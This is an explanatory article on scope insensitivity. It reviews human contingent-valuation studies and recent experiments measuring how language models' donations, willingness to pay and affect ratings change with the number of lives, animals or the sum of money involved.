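# Scope insensitivity in language models: how valuations of lives, animals and goods change with their number

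## What is scope insensitivity, and how is it measured?

Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, means valuing a large quantity of something little or no more than a small quantity of the same thing. "Scope" is the quantity at stake in a question, such as the number of people, animals, dollars or items. The idea developed in the 1980s, when economists were using surveys to price things that nobody sells, such as clean lakes and wild birds, and critics objected that the answers hardly changed with the amount on offer. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These researchers take much of their vocabulary from the human studies and face many of the same pitfalls.

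The best-known of them concerns birds. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a good that has no market price. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers in two malls what they would pay for a programme to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in waste-oil ponds. They told 288 people that the programme would save 2,000 birds, 286 that it would save 20,000, and 281 that it would save 200,000. The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

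The team compared each pair of groups with two nonparametric tests, and no difference was close to significant (the lowest p-value was 0.145). They took this as a failure of the method, because under the standard theory of demand, more of a good is worth more. Noise in the data could have hidden a small effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between the smallest and largest programmes, calculated from the standard deviations in the monograph, runs from about −$21 to +$37. But the data rule out anything close to payments in proportion to the number of birds, which would have risen from $80 to $8,000.

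### Scope elasticity and four curves

Flat and proportional answers are two ends of a range. A convenient way to place a result between them is the scope elasticity, the percentage change in valuation for each one per cent change in quantity. If people value quantity N₁ at V₁ and quantity N₂ at V₂, then

elasticity = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(N₂/N₁).

An elasticity of 1 is proportional and 0 is flat. The bird averages give ln(88/80)/ln(100), or about 0.02. The medians give exactly 0.

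Valuations of small risks to human life give a less extreme result. *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) describes 237 interviews in Herrin, a town of about ten thousand people in southern Illinois. Households said how much more they would pay on their water bills for a filter to remove trihalomethanes, weak carcinogens that form when water is chlorinated. One group offered an average of $3.78 to remove a risk of 0.04 deaths a year per 100,000 people, and another offered an average of $15.23 to remove a risk of 2.43 deaths.

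This rise in risk is about 61-fold in Carson and Mitchell's own table, but popular retellings describe it as 600-fold. The elasticity is therefore about 0.34, rather than the 0.22 that a 600-fold rise would imply. The retellings also tend to omit Carson and Mitchell's conclusion. *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* (Carson and Mitchell, 1995), the paper usually cited for these figures, reports a test that rejects insensitivity to scope. The study covered six risk levels, up to 8.93 deaths per 100,000, and the curves fitted through them have elasticities between 0.36 and 0.63, depending on how Carson and Mitchell handled outliers and each risk's place in the list.

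A recent study found elasticities near the top of that range. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, showed people nine minutes of Amazon rainforest, in a virtual-reality headset or as a video on a tablet, and asked what they would pay to protect 20 per cent of the forest and to protect 50 per cent. The elasticities were 0.588 with the headset and 0.576 with the video. Chung reports that elasticities in earlier environmental studies range from 0.15 to 0.88.

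Half of Chung's 246 participants gave real money, which is relevant here because a language model's dollars are normally hypothetical. Among headset viewers, hypothetical offers averaged £12.00 and £21.35 for the two programmes, about five times the real donations of £2.33 and £4.03. Yet the ratio between the larger and the smaller programme hardly changed, at 1.78 for hypothetical offers and 1.73 for real donations. Among video viewers it fell a little more, from 1.70 to 1.57. So hypothetical amounts may be greatly exaggerated and still give roughly the right elasticity, at least in this experiment.

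Such numbers are not always comparable, because they can come from different formulas. Chung used a midpoint formula, which divides each change by the average of its two endpoints. This agrees closely with the logarithmic formula above over a 2.5-fold range, but not over a wide range. For example, the Herrin figures give 0.34 with the logarithmic formula but would give 0.62 with the midpoint formula.

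An elasticity calculated from only two quantities also can't determine the shape of the curve. Researchers mostly consider four shapes, and the table scales each to a value of 1 at a quantity of 1.

| Curve | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, a·ln(N) + b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | falls from 0.30 over the first tenfold step to 0.12 over the last |
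| Power, k·N^ρ, with ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | 0.5 |
| Proportional | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |

On the power curve, the elasticity is constant and equals the exponent ρ, which some papers call the magnitude exponent. On the logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in quantity adds the same amount of value, so each step is a smaller proportional increase in value than the last. The two curves are hard to tell apart over a short range, and distinguishing them takes at least three widely spaced quantities. When a researcher infers utilities from choices, the scale has no natural zero, so the logarithmic curve's constant b is arbitrary and the curve has no meaningful elasticity. The researcher can still check whether each tenfold increase adds the same amount.

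If total value rises less than proportionally with the number of units, each unit is worth less when there are more of them. On one of the curves Carson and Mitchell fitted to the Herrin data, with an exponent of about 0.36, preventing one expected death is worth roughly $3.5 million (in 1985 dollars) when the filter removes a risk of 0.04 per 100,000, and about $113,000 when it removes a risk of 8.93 per 100,000. The value per death prevented differs about thirtyfold, even though the respondents' answers pass a statistical test for sensitivity to scope.

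### Why the number may not register

Psychologists most often explain scope insensitivity as judgment by prototype. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that when survey respondents name a sum, or jurors set punitive damages, they are expressing an attitude in dollars. Respondents asked about birds in oil ponds picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers. The strength of their feeling about that picture sets the payment, and the picture is the same whether the question mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000. A larger number may add a little to the payment, but it does not multiply it.

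If that is right, a better picture of the quantity ought to help. Chung tried a headset because it might let people grasp the scale of a forest that text reduces to a stock mental image. Headset viewers reported a much stronger sense of being in the rainforest than tablet viewers did, but their valuations were no more sensitive to its area. Nobody in the experiment read plain text, so it cannot show whether either kind of video makes valuations more sensitive to area than a written description does.

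In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people are instead buying moral satisfaction. On this account, people pay for the warm glow of having contributed. How much glow they want depends on the person and perhaps on the cause, but there is no reason it should depend on the number of birds. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) reprints their main telephone survey. Respondents asked about a broad package of environmental services offered $136 on average. A separate group, asked only about disaster preparedness, which was supposed to be one part of the package, offered $152. A third group, asked only about rescue equipment and personnel, which were part of disaster preparedness, offered $123.

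Carson objects that the first group had little reason to suppose "environmental services" included disaster preparedness, which seems fair. Economists have also replied that the motive does not matter, because if someone would really pay the money, the satisfaction is a benefit like any other. That answers the charge that moral satisfaction is not an economic value, but it does not explain why the satisfaction depends so little on how much good the money does. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), in *Contingent Valuation*, cite a test of a related worry, that people name generous sums to please the interviewer. Half of the respondents wrote their answer down and dropped it into a locked ballot box, and their valuations did not differ significantly from those of the rest.

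Psychophysical numbing is an account of scope insensitivity that applies a basic finding of psychophysics, the study of how sensation tracks physical intensity, to the value of lives. The finding is that a fixed change is harder to notice against a stronger background. For example, a candle noticeably brightens a dark room but not a sunlit one. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found the same pattern with lives. In two of their studies, participants judged saving a fixed number of people to be more beneficial when fewer people were at risk overall. Saving 4,500 Rwandan refugees drew more support when their camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another study, participants set the smallest number of lives a treatment would have to save to merit a fixed amount of funding, and they set it much higher for a disease with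 more potential victims.

These experiments vary the number at risk and hold the number saved fixed, whereas the bird study varies the number saved. A person can show either effect without the other. Someone who cares only about the fraction saved, N out of M, values the outcome twice as much when N doubles, so this person has a scope elasticity of exactly 1 and is fully sensitive to the number saved. Doubling M halves the value, so the same person shows full numbing. Someone who ignores both numbers shows scope insensitivity but no numbing. A result of one kind is therefore no evidence for the other, although writers often cite them together.

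The bird questionnaires described the three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, and also gave the absolute numbers. A respondent who focused on the percentages saw three small fractions rather than a hundredfold range.

Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the numbing study, later broadened the idea in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, which describes people who will go to great lengths to help "the one" in need but become indifferent when that person is one of many. This is closer to neglect of the number itself, and people now often use "numbing" in this broader sense.

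### Separate and joint evaluation

Each shopper in the bird study read about one number of birds and named one sum, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The experiment shows that the people who read "2,000" would, on average, have offered about as much if they had received the other questionnaire. It cannot show what they would have said on seeing both numbers, and no single sum was the one a shopper with one questionnaire ought to have named.

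Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which each group of people values only one quantity (or, for a model, each prompt contains only one), from joint evaluation, in which several quantities appear side by side. Economists draw nearly the same distinction between external scope tests, in which separate groups value the different amounts, and internal scope tests, in which the same people value them all. Carson and colleagues note that internal tests have almost always shown people paying more for larger amounts.

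Critics discount those results because someone who sees 20 per cent and 50 per cent in the same interview will want to look consistent, and can do so simply by naming a larger sum for the larger number. Carson counters with a survey about Mono Lake in California, where respondents were evidently not just naming larger sums for more water. They valued the second of three successive rises in the water level more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would have toppled many of the mineral towers for which the lake is famous.

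Still, the amount people offer for a good can depend heavily on what they were asked to value before it. In Kahneman and Knetsch's survey, people who heard only about rescue equipment offered $123 for it, while those who first valued environmental services and disaster preparedness offered $14. Carson points out that economic theory predicts a drop of this sort, because a person who has just committed money to two other causes has less to spend and perhaps less need of another. It is less clear whether the theory predicts a drop of almost 90 per cent.

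In the Herrin survey, each household valued three risk reductions from one of two lists. The largest reduction on the list of smaller risks was 1.33 deaths per 100,000, and households valued it at $23.73. The smallest on the other list was 2.43 deaths per 100,000, and households valued it at only $15.23 because it ranked last on its list. In Carson and Mitchell's regressions, moving up one place on the list raises the payment by more than 40 per cent, in addition to the effect of the risk itself. They interpret this as strategic behaviour, with respondents raising the amounts they stated for the programme they wanted. The same pattern would appear if people answered partly by rank. Under either explanation, some of the sensitivity to scope found in joint evaluation is a response to where an option ranks among the others presented.

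This is one reason not to compare the 0.02 from the bird study with the 0.58 from the Amazon study as if only the subject differed. Chung's participants each valued both programmes, over a range of 2.5 to 1, after a long and vivid presentation, whereas the shoppers in the bird study each valued one, from a printed form, over a range of 100 to 1.

### The dispute over scope tests

Economists have argued for four decades about whether contingent valuation surveys respond to scope. The debate grew heated partly because courts could use such surveys to help set the damages for an oil spill, and both camps had an interest in the outcome. Exxon paid for the bird study. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a foreword to the second edition that the company did not pressure the researchers over their choice of topics or how they did the work, though they knew a jury might see it. In the other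 camp, Richard Carson was the lead author of the survey that the State of Alaska used to assess the damage from the Exxon Valdez.

The argument over scope insensitivity began at a workshop in 1984, where Kahneman presented a graph suggesting that Toronto residents would pay hardly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson later read the values off the graph and found a gap of about 50 per cent between the two amounts. No one had published a statistical test of the difference.

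By 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman were calling this kind of result the main anomaly of contingent valuation. They cited their own results on wilderness areas as well as the bird results, and wrote that they knew of no quantitative tests other than Kahneman's and those Exxon had sponsored. If the only tests found that valuations barely changed with quantity, the natural inference was that the surveys did not measure preferences.

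Carson replied to the critics by listing more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued a larger and a smaller good and offered significantly more for the larger. In a later count, Carson, Flores and Meade found 31 studies that reject insensitivity and four that do not. Carson also reanalyzed the critics' data. Diamond's team had compared what people would pay for three wilderness areas of different sizes and found no significant difference (p = 0.42), but their test ignored the order of the sizes. When Carson regressed payment on acreage, the effect of size was significant at about the 0.01 level. In the same dataset, people offered $28.54 to protect one area with about a tenth of the total acreage and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas.

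His criticism of the bird study was less successful. He objected to the mall setting, the percentage labels and a few very large bids. After trimming the extremes, he found a significant relation between payment and the share of birds saved, but the trimmed averages did not rise at every step, and he conceded that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity. David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. With the two highest bids removed, their averages rose from $54 to $62 to $88, an elasticity of about 0.11.

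Carson and colleagues trace most failures to small samples or poor survey design, and there is decent evidence that design matters. Carson and Mitchell cite an experiment by Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham, who used three different visual aids to describe reductions in the risk of death. With one aid, payments did not vary with the size of the reduction. With another they varied somewhat, and with the third they rose almost in proportion. Implausible scenarios can also affect the results. In a survey about Kentucky horse farms, respondents valued saving all of them less than saving three quarters, apparently because they did not believe anyone could save them all.

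Later evidence is less favourable to the method than Carson's count. Chung cites a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues, in which 27 of 59 studies of non-use values (the worth of a thing to people who will never visit or use it) failed an external scope test. Among studies of forests, seven of eleven failed. The results differ partly because Carson's list covers goods that people use as well as goods they only want to exist, and a study qualified for the list by finding a difference significant at the 10 per cent level.

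More importantly, a scope test checks only for direction, as Carson himself says. The 57 wilderness areas together had about ten times the acreage of the single one and drew less than three times the money, an elasticity of roughly 0.44, yet the comparison passes at p < 0.001. The strong claim that people in such surveys cannot respond to quantity therefore looks wrong, but the defenders' own numbers support the weaker claim that the amounts people offer tend to lag far behind the quantity. The defenders do not regard a lag as a mistake in itself, since budgets are finite and a further unit may be worth less than the one before.

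### What a model can be asked for

A researcher can ask a language model for an amount, a rating or a choice. An amount, such as a donation or a price, has units and a true zero, so the researcher can calculate a scope elasticity directly. A rating scale has a maximum. A model that rates the urgency of helping 10 people in danger as 6 out of 10 cannot give 1,000 people a rating a hundred times as high, so some of the flattening comes from the scale. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of two stated outcomes, which shows which one it prefers but not by how much. To estimate the strength of the preference, the researcher can repeat the choice many times and fit a statistical model, such as a Thurstonian model, that turns noisy choices into a utility for each outcome.

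Separate evaluation also means something slightly different for language models. A person who has valued 2,000 birds remembers it when asked about 200,000, so human studies need a separate group for each question. A model with no memory across conversations can answer both questions afresh. If its two valuations are about the same, they come from a single respondent, whereas the human studies compare different people. A forced choice between two quantities of the same good is joint evaluation, because both numbers are in the prompt.

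## Do models give more when more people need help?

A blogger ran one of the earliest tests of scope insensitivity in a language model, and called it quick and dirty. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. The blogger avoided the bird question, because it presupposes that the model has preferences, and asked for business advice instead. In the prompt, a problem affects X per cent of a company's workforce, and each affected employee loses the equivalent of one working day a week. The blogger asked what share of its revenue the company might reasonably spend on the problem. The model was told to reply with a numerical range as a "gut" reaction, without reasoning, and each value of X was tested in a separate chat.

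The suggested spending rose more slowly than X, and above 25 per cent the model gave the same answer every time.

The blogger then removed the demand for a gut reaction, which changed the answers but not the pattern. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not help either. The reasoning was often flawed, and the final figure did not always follow from it. In another variant, the affected employees could not work at all, and the answers were much the same as when they lost one day a week. So the model gave similar advice to a company losing about 5 per cent of its working time (just over a quarter of the staff, for one day in five) and to a company losing all of it.

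The answers grew with X under only one change, when the blogger asked all the questions in a single chat, from the lowest percentage to the highest. This turns separate evaluation into joint evaluation, so the critics' objection to internal scope tests applies. The model could see its earlier answers and may simply have kept its numbers in order.

This question is better than the one about birds in one respect. Lost work grows in proportion to the number of people who lose it, so an answer that stays the same regardless of that number is harder to justify. But the blogger asked what the company should spend on a solution, not what the solution would be worth, and some solutions cost the same however many people need them. The test also covered only one model, which is now long out of date.

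### Five dollars for one child or three million

In April 2026, a much larger study, Raiyan's *Narrative over Numbers*, ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies and collected almost 52,000 usable answers. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6; OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two sizes of GPT-OSS; xAI's Grok 4; Moonshot's Kimi K2.5; DeepSeek's V3 and the reasoning model R1; Alibaba's Qwen3-235B; IBM's Granite 3.3 8B; and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Each Llama size was tested both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as a version tuned to follow instructions.

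In most of the experiments, Raiyan told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children, for a food crisis in Africa. He then described the people in need. The model chose a whole number of dollars from $0 to $5, rated its reactions, such as how upsetting it found the situation, and gave a brief explanation. Raiyan ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, where a model almost always produces its most probable answer, and ten times at temperature 0.7, where its answers vary more.

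The seventh experiment varied the number of hungry children in Mali, using 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 3 million in separate prompts. Across 2,492 trials, the average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for 3 million. The elasticity between these two averages is about −0.02, compared with about 0.02 for the birds. In one version of the prompts, Raiyan added a comparison to help the model picture the number, such as that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. The comparisons somewhat raised gifts to the two largest groups, but gifts still declined overall.

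Raiyan interprets this as psychophysical numbing and calls the curve concave, meaning that each further victim adds less compassion than the one before. On a concave curve, the gift would keep rising, but more slowly. Here it fell, with 3 million hungry children drawing 28 per cent less than one child. A closer human parallel is compassion fade, in which sympathy and donations drop as the number of victims grows, sometimes starting with the second victim.

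The evidence for a logarithmic shape is also weak. A regression on the logarithm of the number of people explains 6 per cent of the variation in gifts (R² = 0.06), compared with 2 per cent for a regression on the number itself. On a linear scale from 1 to 3 million, the five smaller counts all fall within the first 4 per cent, so the linear regression mostly compares the largest group with the rest. Almost any curve that spread out the smaller counts would have fit better.

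The models also differed in how their gifts changed with the number of children. For Llama 3 70B, the logarithmic regression had an R² of 0.33, and Raiyan describes its decline as steep. For Granite and Qwen3, the R² was 0.00, which Raiyan calls total scale neglect. That description is more convincing for Qwen3 than for Granite. In the first experiment, Granite gave $5 or close to it whichever description it read, so its gifts may have had no room to change. Qwen3 gave an average of $4.29 after one description and $3.40 after another, which shows that its gifts could vary even though they didn't vary with the number of children.

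### What the $5 limit hides

A model that gives anything in this task must give between $1 and $5. If the number of victims grows by a factor of 3 million, the highest possible elasticity is therefore 0.11, or 0.03 if donations start at the $3.29 that the models actually gave to one child. Households' payments for safer water in Herrin had an elasticity of about 0.34. At that elasticity, a donation that started at $3.29 would reach the $5 limit by the fourth child.

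The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores numbers from one that values lives in proportion to their number but runs out of money. A spending limit could hide an increase in giving, but it can't explain the decline from $3.29 to $2.38, which must have another cause.

The decline may be reasonable. Raiyan's prompts state how many children are hungry, not how many the gift would save, and $5 buys about the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or 3 million are. A donor who cares only about how many children get fed has no strong reason to give more when more are hungry. Raiyan's benchmark for a rational agent is a gift that rises with the number of victims, ideally linearly. That benchmark suits a donor who is paying to rescue all the victims, which the prompts don't offer.

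A donor who cares about the share of the problem that the money solves would give less as the number of people in need grows, as people did in the studies of psychophysical numbing. Raiyan's result is evidence of the same pattern in models, but much weaker evidence of how they value the number of people saved.

The wording is another possible explanation. The prompt for a single victim described "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the larger groups were just "children", so the number and the amount of personal detail changed together. Other results suggest that the detail is not the whole explanation. The average gift over the whole experiment was about $2.86, which means the four middle counts averaged about $2.88 if every count had equally many trials. On that assumption, gifts fell by another 50 cents between the middle groups and the group of 3 million, although none of these groups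 had a named child.

Raiyan also tested how much such details matter by describing a single child in six increasingly specific ways. One description gave the child's age, sex, name and home town but, like Amara's, no story. It drew $3.27, less than a description that gave only an age.

The third result comes from the eighth experiment, which compared one child with eight.

### One child or eight

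For this experiment, Raiyan replaced the food crisis with sick children who needed money for treatment, and varied how much detail the prompt gave about them. The least detailed prompts mentioned only a child, or eight children, at a medical centre in sub-Saharan Africa, while the most detailed gave names, ages, looks and habits. The experiment had 8,275 trials.

When no personal details were given, the average gift was $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight, an elasticity of about −0.03. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because little changes apart from the number of children.

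With full descriptions, the average donation was $3.598 for one child and $3.594 for eight. Raiyan calls this perfect quantity neglect. If every trial counts as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 cents either way, so there is little room for even a small rise. The $5 limit also ruled out giving in proportion to the number of children, which would have meant about $29 for the group. Besides the larger number, the group's prompt contained eight short portraits, which may have drawn sympathy of their own and offset the drop in donations that appeared when the children were anonymous.

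Describing the children raised the models' gift to the group of eight by 46 cents and their gift to the single child by 26 cents. This differs from the human experiments by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov that Raiyan adapted, where describing the victims raised donations only when there was a single victim. The larger number of children did not itself increase the models' gifts.

### The identifiable victim effect

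Many people give more to one described person than to a large group they know only as a statistic. Raiyan's first experiment tested for this identifiable victim effect with texts taken almost directly from a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. One text is about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faces starvation. The other gives figures for food shortages in four countries, which add up to about 21 million people.

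The models gave an average of $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the millions, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Raiyan compares this with a d of about 0.10 in a meta-analysis of human studies, and notes that a large replication with people found no effect.

The figure of 0.22 may be too high. It appears to come from only about half of the experiment's 3,726 trials, judging by the degrees of freedom in the analysis of individual models. Raiyan's breakdown by temperature covers all the trials and shows a gap of about 17 cents, with a d of roughly 0.13, which is close to the human figure rather than twice as large.

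The results also vary greatly around the average. The table gives results for eight of the models, with d calculated over both temperatures together and for each separately.

| Model | Gift to one child | Gift to the millions | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined (no variation) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
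| Llama 3 70B, tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The extreme values are less reliable than they look. Kimi K2.5 has the largest effect, but Raiyan lists only 35 trials for it, against 130 for most models. GPT-5.2 favoured the child at temperature 0 and the millions at temperature 0.7, and GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse. A preference that changes direction with a sampling setting is hard to regard as a stable valuation. A large d can also come from very consistent answers rather than a large gap, since d is the gap divided by the variation in answers.

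A model that gives more to one child than to 21 million people is not giving in proportion to their number, but insensitivity to number may not be the only reason, because the texts also differ in other ways. Rokia has a name and a story, and her text includes a promise that the gift will improve her life, while the statistical text includes no promise about what the money will do. A donor could reasonably prefer the gift with the stated result.

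A model that doesn't favour one girl over millions of people may still be insensitive to scope. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave $5 every time, whether the text described the girl or the millions. GPT-5.2 favoured the millions most strongly, but gave them only about a fifth more than it gave the girl.

The models still favored the child when they considered both recipients together. In another of Raiyan's experiments, they divided $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the millions affected, and themselves. On average, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28. This is somewhat stronger evidence of a preference for Rokia than the separate gifts, because the models could have given her share to the fund instead.

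A further difficulty is that, in every experiment after the first, Raiyan told the models that they were participants in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction well is predicting what people give, so it should give less to large groups if people do. Rokia's story is also famous among psychologists, and the models could nearly always describe the identifiable victim effect when Raiyan asked about it.

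In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study that repeated classic psychology experiments on language models, some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A single sentence assigning a persona could also erase, weaken or reverse an effect. The donation experiments could therefore have come out differently without the persona, and Raiyan did not run the experiments on numbers without it.

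### Willingness to pay beyond $5

No one appears to have published a rerun of the bird study on models from 2025 or 2026. Studies of recent models' willingness to pay mostly don't vary the quantity of a public good. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, asked 31 models what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, and most answers were between €50 and €200. Elasticity can't be calculated from these answers because they all concern the same quantity. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, inferred what models would pay for features of a trip, but those features don't include a number of people or animals to help.

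The closest thing to an uncapped scope test is a water quality study from October 2026, *Validity Without Ground Truth*. Alexander and Kling gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the text of a published survey of American households. Each model advised a family of four on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost the family a fixed tax every year for five years. Each model gave its advice ten times at each of ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000. Alexander and Kling then estimated the tax at which the model would recommend a yes vote half the time, and treated this as its willingness to pay.

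The clean-up covered the family's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or a region about 25 times as large that included the family's watershed. The table compares the two newest models with the people in the original survey for a clean-up that raises water quality by one level on a six-level scale. The models' figures are for a household income of $75,000, roughly the average in the human sample.

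| | Own watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region | Elasticity, own watershed to region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 | −0.02 |

The models' amounts are several times larger than the human ones but hardly grow with the area. For the other two types of clean-up in the study, the elasticities that can be calculated for these models range from −0.04 to 0.12. The negative values come from Sonnet 5 and are within the margin of error.

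A low elasticity is less surprising here than in the bird study, because families care most about the water near their home and nearly all of the extra area is elsewhere. Economic theory requires only that the whole region be worth at least as much to a family as the part where they live. Sonnet 5 and Terra met this standard in every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

Distance cannot fully explain these answers, though. Sonnet 5 would have the family pay $462 for one distant watershed on its own, but only $308 more for the whole region than for the home watershed, although the region adds the equivalent of about 24 other watersheds. Terra's answers are odd in the same way, with $925 for one distant watershed and $443 for all the extra area together. Paying $1,155 for its own watershed would leave the family with less to spend, but that is less than 2 per cent of its income.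 These figures look more like the nested packages in Kahneman and Knetsch's telephone survey, where people offered about as much for a part as for the whole.

The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, did worse. In five of eight comparisons, they gave the region a lower value than the family's own watershed, although only one of these reversals was statistically significant when Alexander and Kling fitted a curve to the votes. Alexander and Kling count such a reversal as a mistake rather than a preference, because an adviser should not recommend paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more.

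The smallest models' votes gave no usable valuation in most cases. In the first round of the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. But when Alexander and Kling asked it to name the highest acceptable tax for a household earning $100,000, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650. Judged only by its votes, the model would have seemed completely insensitive to both scope and price.

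## Do valuations of money and goods grow with the amount?

The form of a question can change both the size of a model's valuation, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5, and how strongly its answers respond to quantity. The clearest evidence comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), which asked models how they would feel about winning or losing sums from £0.20 to £12. In one condition the model saw each sum alone, in another it also saw its earlier ratings, and in the last it rated all the sums in a single list.

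In the basic version, the prompt describes a bet on one of two shapes, with a 50 per cent chance of winning (or losing) a stated sum and otherwise nothing. The model rates how it will feel if the win or loss happens, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg used 20 different sums, each as a gain and as a loss, and ran each bet 30 times on each of nine instruction-tuned models. They fitted a power curve, rating = β·x^ρ, separately to gains and losses, where β is the rating of £1 and ρ is the magnitude exponent.

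The table gives the exponents when each model saw one sum at a time. The last two columns are ratings calculated from the fitted curves for the smallest loss and the largest loss, which is 60 times the smallest.

| Model | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Losing £0.20 | Losing £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | −29 | −31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −14 | −24 |
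| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | −16 | −34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | −8 | −32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | −17 | −35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −12 | −23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | −4 | −20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | −18 | −34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −8 | −25 |

All 18 exponents are between 0.01 and 0.37, so ratings rise only slowly with the sum, and hardly at all for GPT-4o mini. Marks and Vollberg did not fit a logarithmic curve, which would have nearly the same shape as a power curve at exponents this low.

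They compare these exponents with 0.88, the standard human estimate, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. But that figure comes from people's choices between gambles, not from ratings of how a win would feel. Few people would say that winning £10 would make them ten times as happy as winning £1, even if they treat it as ten times the money when they choose. So part of the gap between 0.2 and 0.88 comes from the difference between rating and choosing.

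Eight of the nine models also rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only for amounts above about £2. People, by contrast, usually give losses more weight when they make choices.

### The effect of seeing other sums

Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in all three conditions. They also repeated the experiment with a story in which a trading app shows that a stock has risen or fallen by between 0.2 and 12 per cent. In the story, the model cannot remember whether it owns the stock, and it rates how it would feel to find that it does. Each cell in the table gives the exponent for gains, then for losses.

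| Model and task | One sum alone | Earlier ratings in view | All in one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, gambling | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, gambling | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, share prices | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Kimi K2.5, share prices | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |

The difference between the first and last columns is large. At an exponent of 0.2, a £10 gain is rated about 1.6 times (10^0.2) as high as a £1 gain. At 0.95, it is rated 8.9 times as high. On Kimi K2.5's fitted curves, winning £1 rates about 18 and winning £10 about 29 when each sum appears alone. In the list, the same wins rate about 5 and 42, even though the list prompt told the model to treat each trial as a separate, independent scenario.

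In 25 of its 30 runs of the gambling list, GPT-5 nano reached near-perfect proportionality by copying the amounts, rounded to whole numbers, so that a £12 win rated 12 and a £12 loss −12. In the share-price list it did this in 13 of 30 runs, and in the others its ratings followed a steeper straight line. The exponent of 0.98 therefore shows that GPT-5 nano applied a consistent rule to the list. It doesn't show that the model worked out how each sum would feel and found the feelings proportional.

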